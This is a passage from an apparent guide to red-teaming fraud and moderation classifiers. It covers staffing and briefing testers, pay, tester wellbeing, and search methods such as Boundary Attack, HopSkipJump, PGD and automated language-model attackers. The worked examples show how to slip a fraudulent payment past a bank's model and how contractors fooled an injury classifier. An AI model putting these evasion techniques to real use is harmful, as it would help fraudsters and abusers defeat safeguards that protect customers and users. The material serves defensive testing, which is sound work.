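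Training may not be the reason for the examiners' lead. The passport office had no formal selection test, but people who were good at the work may have chosen to stay in it. There were also only seven examiners, and their scores varied widely, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than 21 points. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had ordinary officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and neither experience nor training explained why some officers did very well.

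Natural talent can apparently match training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* tested seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face recognition but no professional training. They scored 97% on a test with pairs of pictures, against 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. On the passport task, the three groups scored 76%, 69% and 46%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant, but with only seven super-recognisers the study could easily have missed a real difference. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners agreed with one another more and used the whole scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end. For a red team that has to defend its labels to a sceptical model owner, consistent and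 graded judgements may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

A team hiring people for such work should therefore test them on examples with known answers, whatever their job title. These studies measured only how well people spot impostors, which is a different skill from choosing an impostor who will fool the software. The results about faces also do not apply to examining paper, printing and security features, which requires other knowledge.

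### A 28% improvement of an unknown number

Companies that supply experts publish much more impressive results. CleverX recruits specialists for business clients. Its *Strengthening fraud defenses with 28% better attack detection* describes how 14 fraud experts tested an unnamed American payment processor's system over eight weeks, and reports a "28% detection boost".

The case study does not give the starting detection rate, the number of attacks or a description of the test set. If the system had caught half of the attacks before, a 28% improvement could mean that it now caught 64% (a relative increase) or 78% (an increase in percentage points). The last two weeks of the project combined improvements with retesting, so the processor may have measured the gain on the same attacks that its engineers had just fixed the system to catch. In that case, a large improvement would be almost guaranteed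 and would be weak evidence that the system could catch new attacks.

CleverX says that the improvements did not affect the user experience, but it gives no false-positive rate, so the processor may have simply lowered its threshold. Even a carefully measured gain would not show the value of domain experts, because the panel also included data scientists who had built fraud-detection systems, and no second team tested the system without the investigators.

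CleverX's other example, *How an AI firm improved content moderation with 32% better evasion prevention*, credits 20 content safety experts with an improvement for another unnamed client, but it also gives no baseline, sample, test set or comparison group. The experts may well have helped both clients, but the percentages don't show how much, and a company that sells access to experts has a reason to publish its best projects.

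### What experts miss, dispute and cost

Investigators learn mainly from detected cases, and none of them has experience with the frauds that went unnoticed. When asked to invent a realistic attack, they may therefore produce a variation on last year's. This is an argument from how people gain expertise, and the studies of passport staff support it only indirectly. They show that long experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, which is a different weakness from anchoring on old cases. An automated search doesn't anchor on old cases unless its designers start it from the experts' examples.

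Experts also disagree with one another. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed the material. At least two clinicians independently assessed each item the model had failed five times (6.4% of items). The team then removed or rewrote every item on which the experts could not agree. This produces clean labels, but a red team that did the same would lose many of the cases nearest the boundary, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. It makes more sense to keep those cases, record how the experts split and report them separately. If two policy specialists disagree about a post, the policy may be unclear, which changing the model won't fix.

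The objection that experts cost too much is the hardest to assess. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, reviewed exercises in which payments ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts, but the participants did different amounts of work. None of the paper's case studies gave the complete monetary cost. Nobody can calculate the cost of a useful finding from these reports, so it is hard to check whether experts are worth their fee.

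### How well supported each contribution is

The evidence that domain experts help is strongest for judging changed inputs. Face examiners have outperformed novices in controlled tests, and the choice of judge has been shown to change red-teaming results. Even for this task, the evidence is much better for faces than for fraud or speech. Support for the experts' other contributions rests largely on argument, but a team could test each of them at moderate cost.

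| Contribution | Present support | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible inputs | Real constraints, such as passports that are hard to alter. No measured advantage over a well-briefed engineer. | Experts and engineers sort the same inputs. The team then tries to carry out a sample. |
| Cost and earnings | Argument. | Compare experts' estimates with figures from closed investigations. |
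| Whether it is still abuse | Controlled tests for faces. Argument for payments and posts. | Experts and lay testers label the same altered inputs, including some with known answers. |
| Current abuse | Many failures found in expert exercises, without lay groups for comparison. | Both groups test the same model for the same number of hours. |
| Ranking by harm | Argument. | Compare the rankings with the losses or injuries of the following year. |

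Until someone runs such tests, a team with one investigator for two days should probably have the investigator correct the threat model before the search begins and sort the results afterwards, rather than type in attacks, which lay testers and programs can do in far larger numbers. The investigator should still spend an hour or two exploring freely, in case they know of an attack that nobody thought to include in the scope.

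## Staffing, briefing and protecting the test team

Besides the domain expert, a test needs people to run the attacks, decide which ones succeeded and repair the system. How an organisation chooses, instructs and pays these people affects what they find, and some of the work can harm them.

### Who does what

Even a small exercise needs people in five roles. A domain expert decides which attacks a real offender would bother trying. A machine-learning specialist runs the test copy, operates any programs that search for attacks and works out why an attack succeeded. A judge decides whether each result meets the definition of failure the team agreed on in advance. The classifier's owner provides access and later has to fix what the team finds. Someone else has the authority to stop the test, for example if it blocks real customers or distresses a tester. Lay testers and programs can make most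 of the attack attempts.

In a small team, the domain expert and the specialist can also attack, but the judge should neither attack nor own the classifier. Suppose a bank counts a fraudulent order as a failure only if nobody reverses it before dispatch, and an investigator cancels one while the parcel is on the loading dock. A tester who hopes for a long list of findings will say that the parcel had already left, and the owner will disagree because he or she would have to explain the failure to senior managers.

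The owner shouldn't have the power to stop the test either, because bad results would give them a reason to end it early. Whoever has that power needs a short written list of grounds for using it, and should record why they stopped any test.

### Staff, outside firms, bounties and public events

Most companies start with their own staff. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by Microsoft researchers, notes that employees usually have secure jobs and understand the technology. But they may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. An outside firm is further from the product team, but the client pays it and negotiates what it may test.

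In a bounty, a company offers the public a reward for each valid finding. Twitter ran one in 2021 for bias in its picture-cropping software (Park, Barreto and colleagues, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). A public exercise gathers volunteers for a single event. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, for example, more than 2,000 people, including complete novices, attacked chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues point out that organisers have to negotiate access with the companies, and then depend on the companies' goodwill to act on the results.

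| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Weak. The testers' employer wants the product to launch. | Best. Code, logs and past cases. | Best, but testers get used to the same defences. |
| Outside firm | Better, though the client pays. | Whatever the contract allows. | Ends with the contract. |
| Bounty | Testers choose what to attack. The company decides what earns a reward. | Usually inputs and outputs only. | Can stay open for years, but the testers change. |
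| Public exercise | Many kinds of people, on terms the company accepts. | An interface built for the event. | One event. |

Bounties and public exercises suit chatbots better than fraud models, because getting a chatbot to insult someone does little damage, while a volunteer who finds a way to get stolen cards approved could sell the method. A bank can reduce this risk by inviting only vetted testers and giving them a copy of the model with invented cardholders, but this largely closes the exercise to the public.

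For regular testing, an internal team with a judge from outside the company is probably the best compromise. The team knows the system and can test every new version. Hiring an outside judge for a few days costs much less than hiring a whole outside team, and it makes the judging independent, which is where the conflict of interest is greatest.

### How organisations get in the way

*Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms and two on government projects. More than half the participants had less than a year's experience.

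Testing often came too late to change much. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it could come just before public release. By then, fixing a basic flaw means expensive rework and a delayed launch. Testers also faced pressure over results. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later. Another tester's team paused the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop. Both testers worked for outside firms, so outside testers can face this pressure too.

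The testers also tended to have little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and elsewhere the entire red team was four part-time interns. A junior tester who finds a serious flaw may have to persuade people who can cancel the project or fire the tester.

Other organisations allowed the testing but kept it narrow. One outside expert was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat them, a test that would miss any harm expressed in other words. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. One manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming engineers had fixed them. Another participant said testers who knew how the developers had trained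 a model looked for faults in the same places the developers did.

The study has fewer examples of organisations that helped. One company recruited aggressive users to attack alongside its professional testers. The study recommends involving red teams throughout development, when changes are cheaper and cause less resentment. It can't show how common the problems are, because the researchers recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts. Banks may also differ from companies racing to launch chatbots. Still, guarding against such pressure takes little effort. Before the test, the team can agree that serious findings will go to someone senior to the classifier's owner, and that the report will list every attack that anyone told the testers not to try.

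### Writing the briefing

Testers also depend on what their instructions tell them to look for. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. The thirteen dimensions on which they varied cover:

- the task: how specific the risk is, what system to attack and through which interface, and which actions are forbidden
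- the explanation: length, examples and definitions of harm
- the people: expertise, roles and incentives
- the organisation: time and query limits, whether testers work simultaneously, the format of reports and the method of scoring

To test whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real briefings, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest was about making a particular poison. An automated attacker produced 100 attacks from each set and sent them to five language models, making 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable replies.

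| Feature of the briefing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. It comes from comparing the five original briefings, some with each feature and some without, and these also differed in many other ways.

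The researchers deliberately varied the detail about the risk, but the pattern isn't consistent. Success recovered at the most detailed level only for psychological harm, rising from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, it fell with each increase in detail. One explanation is that naming a dangerous request made well-guarded models refuse it. That could not happen with a card-fraud model, because its input is the payment and doesn't include the tester's instructions. The experiment also had no human testers, who may use instructions differently from programs, and no classifiers like those that banks or platforms use.

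Leaving the definition of failure out of a briefing because of this evidence would therefore be a mistake. If approvals under €50 don't count as failures, a tester who doesn't know this will waste attempts on €40 payments. The experiment does support using more than one briefing. A platform testing its threat classifier could ask some testers to get any threat past it, show others a few past threats in coded language, and ask a third group for threats that reveal where the victim lives. If one group finds nothing, its briefing may be the reason.

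The team should keep every version of the instructions and include them with the results. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions. If the exact text would help attackers, they suggest describing it along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

Automated help can make inexperienced testers much more productive. Park and colleagues asked 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, to attack a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without. About half had the assistance first. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while the students decided what to send and submit. Their average success rate was 14.2% with assistance and 4.0% without, and they tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with it and 2.5 without. However, 35 students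 did not succeed in either session.

Six students also described being anchored by the suggestions, including one who began writing attacks in the same style. But the messages students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one. Students may have learned from the suggestions, or those who chose to write their own messages in the assisted session may have been better at it.

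Assistance with judging worked less well. The tool flagged 275 of the 310 messages in the assisted session as producing a failure, but the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. Yet the students recorded the same category of failure as the tool for 96% of the flagged messages. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. A paid judge would presumably take more care than students in a short class exercise, but it is easy to agree with a verdict already on the screen. The judge should therefore decide before looking at the tool's answer.

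In *Organization Matters*, 11 of 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester, however, found ChatGPT useful for turning a single piece of false information into many versions. In an opinion article, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar division of labour, in which an expert writes an attack and a program varies it. This suits classifier testing because one investigator's idea can become hundreds of payments or posts, and a person only has to check those that get past the classifier.

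### What to pay for

Paying for each finding encourages testers to report the same weakness repeatedly. Suppose a bank pays testers €200 for each fraudulent order it approves, and a tester finds that it approves early-morning flower orders. The tester can order from ten shops and collect €2,000 for one weakness. Paying for each separate cause avoids this, but the judge then has to decide which findings share a cause, and that decision affects how much testers earn.

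Testers paid by the hour have less reason to exaggerate and can report that they found nothing, but they earn no more for a difficult search than for an easy one. A sensible mixture is an hourly rate plus a small bonus for a kind of attack nobody else has tried. The linguists who guided crowdworkers in the earlier trial used bonuses in much the same way. Feffer and colleagues found incentives ranging from fixed pay and prizes to appeals to help make AI safe, but they could not compare them in their simulations.

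Compensation can also bias outside experts. Gillespie and colleagues report that some AI companies reward them with prestige, free use of the product or job opportunities instead of money. An expert who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to soften criticism. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date also has a conflict of interest, and shouldn't set the testers' pay or decide whether to rehire them.

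### Protecting people from the material

Fraud testing is seldom upsetting, but people testing a moderation system may spend days looking at threats, sexual abuse and graphic violence. Little research covers how this affects red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues draw on studies of content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder or secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma. Red-teamers may also have to invent abuse and think like the person committing it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values.

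Companies don't always divide disturbing test work fairly. At one described in *Organization Matters*, some men who were uncomfortable testing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave all of that testing to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies in the paper offered no formal psychological support. Testers should be able to refuse disturbing material without giving a reason or losing pay.

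The evidence for particular protections is uneven. Support from colleagues who do similar work is the best supported, because research on content moderators has found it important. A team can provide it by having testers work in pairs and giving them paid time to talk afterwards. Limiting exposure also makes sense, because the concern is about repeated exposure, but no safe number of hours has been established. Organisers have also used warnings, breaks and a choice of topics. These are reasonable and cost little, but Gillespie and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether they work. Zhang and colleagues suggest redrawing realistic images in an artistic style and introducing new testers to harsher material gradually, but these proposals are also untested.

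Offering testers a therapist isn't enough if they are afraid to use one. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one public event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid help because of stigma or, at work, fear of losing their jobs. They add that monitoring testers' moods can turn into surveillance. An outside counsellor who never tells the employer who attended would avoid some of these problems.

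Automation doesn't remove the exposure, because someone still has to read the results. Feffer and colleagues encountered stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the output of their automated attacks. Whoever judges the results therefore needs the same protection as the testers. Classifier teams have one advantage over people who test chatbots, because a classifier returns only a score or a decision, while a chatbot can produce something horrible without warning. The team supplies the abusive material, so it can check a small set in advance and tell each tester what the set contains.

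### A schedule for a small exercise

This schedule is for the invented bank whose scope allows 100 stolen cards and 500 payments. The hours are illustrative. Two testers make most of the attempts, and the schedule shows their combined hours.

| Day | Work | Domain expert | Specialist | Testers | Judge | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the threat model, agree on failures, write the briefings | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
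| 2 | Check the test copy and records, practise | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | First search: 200 payments, broad briefing, no suggestions | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Judge the results, discuss what nobody tried | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Second search: 200 payments, with examples and automated suggestions | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Repeat the best attack on 20 fresh cards: 100 payments | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
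| 7 | Judge the remaining results, rank them by harm | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | Write the report, hand over to the owner | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | **Total** | **16** | **21** | **33** | **16** | **7** |

The total is 93 hours, plus about an hour for the person with authority to stop the test, who approves the plan on the first day and stays on call. The domain expert spends two hours on day 3 exploring freely. The testers start without examples or suggestions so that they try their own ideas before seeing anyone else's. If the second search finds more, the bank can't credit the new briefing alone, because the testers will also have had more practice.

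The two testers spend a total of 25 hours on the searches and the repeat trial, which fits into three days here. On a platform testing with abusive posts, the same work would take seven days if each tester could spend only two hours a day with the material. A manager who promises results within a week is therefore also setting how much abuse the testers will see each day.

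## How testers search for inputs that cross the boundary

Once testers have a target, a threat model and a briefing, they can search for inputs that the system gets wrong. Their search methods differ mainly in how much information they need from the system. A tester who sees only "approved" or "declined" must search differently from one who can read the score or inspect the model. More access usually makes a search faster, but fast searches often return inputs that no attacker could send.

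### Cases that people write

Testers need the least access to the system when an expert writes the cases. A fraud investigator can write fifty fraudulent orders before seeing the system, and the team then needs only one decision from it on each. Every case should come with the decision the system ought to make and the reason for it. The method misses anything the expert doesn't think of. It also reveals little about where the boundary lies. If the bank approves a €400 order and blocks a €700 one, the boundary could be anywhere in between.

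Testers learn more per attempt from paired inputs, which differ in only one respect. In some pairs, the difference should change the decision. "I'm coming to your house tonight and you'll regret it" is a threat, while "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'll bring the cake" is not. A classifier that removes both is probably reacting to the words they share. In other pairs, the difference shouldn't matter, such as when only the first name in a threat changes. Functional tests for hate speech use many pairs of both kinds.

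Pairs are harder to build for payments because fields rarely change alone. Sending an order to another country also changes the shipping cost and the distance from the cardholder's home, so an expert has to say which fields must change together. Pairs also test only the differences that someone already suspected might matter.

### Searching with decisions alone

Programs can search for differences that nobody suspected. Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) and HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) are two well-known ones that need only the classifier's final decision. Both were designed for images, but an example with two features is enough to show how they work.

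The bank in the earlier example blocks a card payment when 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 4.5 is above 0, where x₁ is the amount in hundreds of euros and x₂ is the number of recent payments. The tester doesn't know this formula and has only one payment that the bank blocks (€600 on a card with two recent payments) and one that it allows (€100 on a card with one). The tester tries the point halfway between them, keeps it and whichever of the two payments got the opposite decision, and repeats the process with that pair.

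| Query | Amount | Recent payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €350.00 | 1.5 | Allowed |
| 2 | €475.00 | 1.75 | Allowed |
| 3 | €537.50 | 1.875 | Blocked |
| 4 | €506.25 | 1.8125 | Allowed |

Four queries have narrowed a gap of €500 to €31.25, and ten would narrow it to about 50 cents. But this finds only the point where one line crosses the boundary, and another point on the boundary may suit the attacker better, so the program then moves along the boundary. From the last allowed point, adding €40 gets the payment blocked, but adding €40 and subtracting 0.2 from the number of recent payments gets it approved. The new point is closer to the €600 payment the attacker originally wanted.

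Boundary Attack takes random steps of this kind and keeps the ones that stay on the allowed side and end nearer the original. HopSkipJump tries a batch of small random changes u₁, u₂, …, and sets φ to 1 for each change the bank allows and −1 for each one it blocks. The average of φu then points roughly towards the allowed side. The program steps in that direction, halves the distance to the original again, and repeats. HopSkipJump typically needs fewer queries than Boundary Attack. On this bank, both would end up near €580 and 1.6 recent payments, the point on the boundary closest to the original.

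These searches tend to find only inputs similar to the one they started from. If the bank also approves stolen-card orders for flowers placed before six in the morning, a search that starts from an afternoon phone order will probably never find them. The investigator's fifty cases are useful here because each one the bank wrongly approves can serve as a new starting point.

With live payments, unlike images, each attempt can become part of the card's history, so a thief who retries the same amount may do so with a higher count of recent payments. On a test copy, the team can reset the card after every query, so a search that works there may fail in production or need far more cards than the thief can afford.

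### Searching with scores and gradients

A tester who sees the score can tell when a change helps even though the decision stays the same. The bank blocks payments of both €600 and €550 on a card with two recent payments, but the score falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the tester knows to keep lowering the amount. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses the score this way. It changes a random square patch of an image, keeps the change if the score moves the right way, and otherwise tries another patch. A table of payment data has no patches, so a tester would have to change small groups of related fields. Random search can still miss a failure that needs several changes at once if each change alone moves the score the wrong way.

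With access to the model's internals, a tester can use gradients to adjust every feature at once. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π_F(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the input after k steps, y is its true class, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about that class. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each feature to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, α sets the step size, and Π_F moves the result to the nearest point in F, the set of permitted inputs. For images, F usually contains every picture that differs too little from the original for people to notice.

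For a fraudulent payment, making the model more wrong means lowering the fraud score. With α at 0.2, each step takes €20 off the amount and 0.2 off the number of recent payments. Starting from €600 and two recent payments, the first step lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2, and the second lowers it to −0.1, which crosses the boundary. The amount is then €560, and the number of recent payments is again 1.6.

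PGD needs a model with useful gradients, such as a neural network. The ensembles of decision trees that are common in finance don't have them, because their scores change in jumps. A tester can instead run PGD on a neural network trained as a substitute and try the results on the real model, but they may not work. Only 15 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed measured whether attacks on tabular data carry over from one model to another.

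### Why the answer may be impossible

The boundary search's answer includes 1.6 recent payments, but a card can only have a whole number of them. If the tester rounds the answer to a payment of €580 with two recent payments, it scores 0.4 and the bank blocks it. The search also misses the thief's better option, which is to wait until only one recent payment counts. The bank would then approve any payment up to €700.

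The program missed it because it was minimising distance, and it counted giving up €100 as the same size of change as waiting for one payment to drop out of the count, though a thief loses almost nothing by waiting an hour. Rounding at the end couldn't help because the search had already settled on the wrong part of the boundary.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much difference such constraints make. They tested a tree-based model that sorts network traffic into harmless connections and several kinds of attack, using two numbers (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categories (the protocol and the state of the connection). The model classified 99.3% of a sample of 1,000 records correctly. The researchers ran the original versions of Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, then constrained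 versions that rounded the byte count and allowed exactly one protocol and one state per record.

| Method and aim | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any change of class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump, any change of class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, attack passes as harmless | 100% | 12.2% |
| HopSkipJump, attack passes as harmless | 100% | 48.3% |

Nearly all the successful inputs from the unconstrained attacks were invalid. A connection state can only be 1 (on) or 0 (off), but HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739. The researchers' tool, AURORA, gives less weight to inputs that break the data's rules or lie far from the original. This adjustment reduced the success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%.

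The constrained figures are probably too low, though, because the tool repaired each input only after the attack had finished, which made some inputs stop working, much like the €580 payment. A third method, A2PM, is designed for tables and keeps numbers within ranges seen in the data and swaps only categories that occur together. It changed the model's answer for 89.2% of the records and took 0.17 seconds, compared with about seven minutes for the constrained Boundary Attack.

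Realistic constraints made image methods look weak against this model, but they didn't make it safe. AURORA combines its results into a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unconstrained methods, which the tool labels "robust", but only 13 against A2PM and the constrained methods. A team that had tried only the unconstrained methods could have approved a model that a realistic attack can fool in a fraction of a second.

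ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the score, found no failures, probably because a tree model's score doesn't respond to small changes in the input. Reporting only that a score-based attack found nothing would have been true but badly misleading.

These results come from one model and four features of network traffic. The paper gives running times but no query counts, so readers can't tell whether an outsider could make enough queries to run these searches. Its constraints also check each field separately, so some of the inputs that passed may have contained values that can't occur together.

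### How experts' constraints enter the search

Dyrmishi and colleagues sort constraints into three kinds. Some features, such as a date of birth, can't change, so the program masks them. Others can take only certain values, so the program rounds or clips them. The hardest constraints involve several features, such as a total debt that must equal the sum of a mortgage and a credit-card balance. For these, a program can recalculate the total after each step, add a penalty for breaking the rule, or use a solver to find the nearest input that satisfies it. Only 13 of the 53 studies dealt with all three kinds.

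In PGD, the constraints define F. If the thief can't alter the number of recent payments, F contains only payments with that number fixed at two, and the search ends at €500. If the thief can wait, F also contains payments with one recent payment or none, and the program should search each of these cases separately. The difficult part is knowing whether the thief can wait, which is a question for an investigator.

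Experts can also change how the program measures the size of a step. One method in the review assigns each possible change a cost based on what it would cost in reality, then searches for the sequence of changes that crosses the boundary at the lowest total cost. Another study adapted Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to fraud detection, using a distance measure that reflected how likely a human investigator was to check each field. Under this measure, even a large change to a field that nobody checks counts as a small step.

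A generative model can instead learn the rules from past data, but the review cites research in which up to 99% of the records that such models generated broke known constraints. Experts' rules can be wrong too. If an investigator declares that no thief would order flowers, the program will miss fraudulent flower orders that get through. The team should therefore keep the inputs that its constraints reject and have someone, preferably not the person who wrote the rules, look through a sample of them.

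### People with a tool

Text is harder for a program to search, because someone has to judge whether a rewritten sentence still means the same thing. One solution is for people to write the text while software suggests edits. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their classifier took three sentences of a story and a fourth written by a language model, and was meant to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. The attackers were contractors with no special knowledge of violence. The researchers chose the task partly because non-experts could recognise a failure.

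The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. It used both the score and the gradients, so the contractors had more access to the classifier than an outsider would. The table shows the average number of minutes contractors spent per failure found, with 95% confidence intervals, for the original classifier and for one the researchers had retrained on earlier failures.

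| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports in its conference proceedings abstract that the time without tools tripled. The final version gives the figures above, an increase of 2.2 times with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

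The tool cut the time contractors needed to find a failure by about a third against the original classifier and by two-fifths against the retrained one. Retraining had added 24 minutes to an unaided search. The tool offset most of that gain, since contractors using it against the retrained classifier needed only 6 minutes more than unaided contractors had needed against the original. A figure like "44 minutes to find a failure" therefore means little without a description of the tools used.

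The time testers take to find a failure can still distinguish classifiers when ordinary testing no longer does. On about 100,000 ordinary passages, the original and retrained versions each missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. In the main comparison, where contractors used the tool, Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which it was, and stopped the clock after five minutes of inactivity. Other people then checked each claimed failure and confirmed an injury in 84% of the passages.

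The time it takes to find failures doesn't show how bad they are or whether they are new. Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its first announcement had been too positive. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and most of the failures they found were borderline. Many contractors kept reusing the same simple tactics. A researcher then used the same tool and, in about 40 minutes, wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The retrained classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

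Redwood Research also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, much of the extra time went into disguising familiar tricks. The time needed also depends on who is attacking. Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, reported that obvious tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, and that people with a background in creative writing were among the best attackers.

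### Language models as testers

The Redwood researchers also tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job, but gave up. Its attacks were too similar, and many were harmless passages that a classifier had wrongly rejected, while the researchers wanted passages describing injuries that the classifier had wrongly accepted. Language models write far better now, but testers still need to check their attacks for variety and validity.

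*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test to a moderation team's problem, though it is fairly old. It tested attacks on Perspective API, a public classifier that scores comments for toxicity. Each method was given 25 toxic comments and had to produce new ones that both fooled the classifier and belonged to a kind of abuse missing from the examples, such as threats. Swapping words for synonyms fooled the classifier 6% to 20% of the time. Polyjuice, a program based on a small language model, fooled it 35% to 49% of the time, but mostly stayed with the kinds of abuse it had started from. The paper's own method, which had a large language model think of a new kind of abuse and then rewrite the comment to fit, met both conditions at most 5% of the time, and no method exceeded 6%. Today's models would presumably do better, but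 these results don't show by how much.

Training an attacker to succeed can further narrow the range of attacks it tries. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to get harmful answers out of another, rewarding it only for success. To track variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between attacks aimed at the same harmful answer. After 24 updates, this average was 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's across the three runs. Over the same period, the success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

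The narrowing was slow to appear. In two of the runs variety first increased, at one point to 1.66 times its initial level, and the formal checks a third and two-thirds of the way through showed no loss by the study's criterion. A team that checks variety only once, early on, could easily conclude it has no problem.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that, among its trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. This seems to contradict Tava's result, but it compares different attackers, whereas Tava followed the same ones over time. The paper also found that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of its best trained attackers, which fits Tava's result. Rewarding only success has the same flaw as paying human testers for each finding.

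This research uses "valid" more loosely than a fraud team might assume. For Tava, an attack was valid if it had between 20 and 1,499 characters and didn't open with a stock refusal. At every stage, at least 97% of the attacks met this standard, which shows that the program was working but not that a real attacker would send such messages. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper about an automated tester for OpenAI's models, comes closer to addressing whether an attack is feasible, noting that real attackers can't control everything about the system they attack. The check most worth copying is in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which has experts audit a sample of the reported failures to estimate how many are false.

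Apart from Perspective API, the targets in these studies were chatbots and similar systems. Some kinds of validity are easier to check with a payment model, because it would reject a malformed order at once. The tendency to repeat a successful trick probably carries over to other systems, because it comes from the reward and depends little on the target.

### Combining the searches and knowing when to stop

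Some programs already divide the work between a cheap method and an expensive one. One attack in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review tries a fast gradient search first, and runs a slow evolutionary search only on the inputs where that fails. A team can treat its experts' time in the same way:

1. The expert writes the constraints and a few starting cases for every kind of attack in the scope.
2. Programs search from each starting case with the same number of attempts, so that one easy weakness doesn't use up the budget.
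3. The judge checks a sample of the successes, and the team groups the confirmed ones by cause.
4. The expert looks at what the programs keep repeating, writes new starting cases well away from it, and the next round begins.

Testers can stop searching when two rounds in a row produce no new cause, provided they have given every kind of attack its share of attempts. Two rounds is a judgement call, and a bank with more at stake might want four.

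The Good–Turing estimate helps testers judge how much is left to find. It estimates the chance that the next failure will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of confirmed failures. If 40 failures have nine causes between them, and four of those causes have appeared only once, that chance is about 4/40, or 10%.

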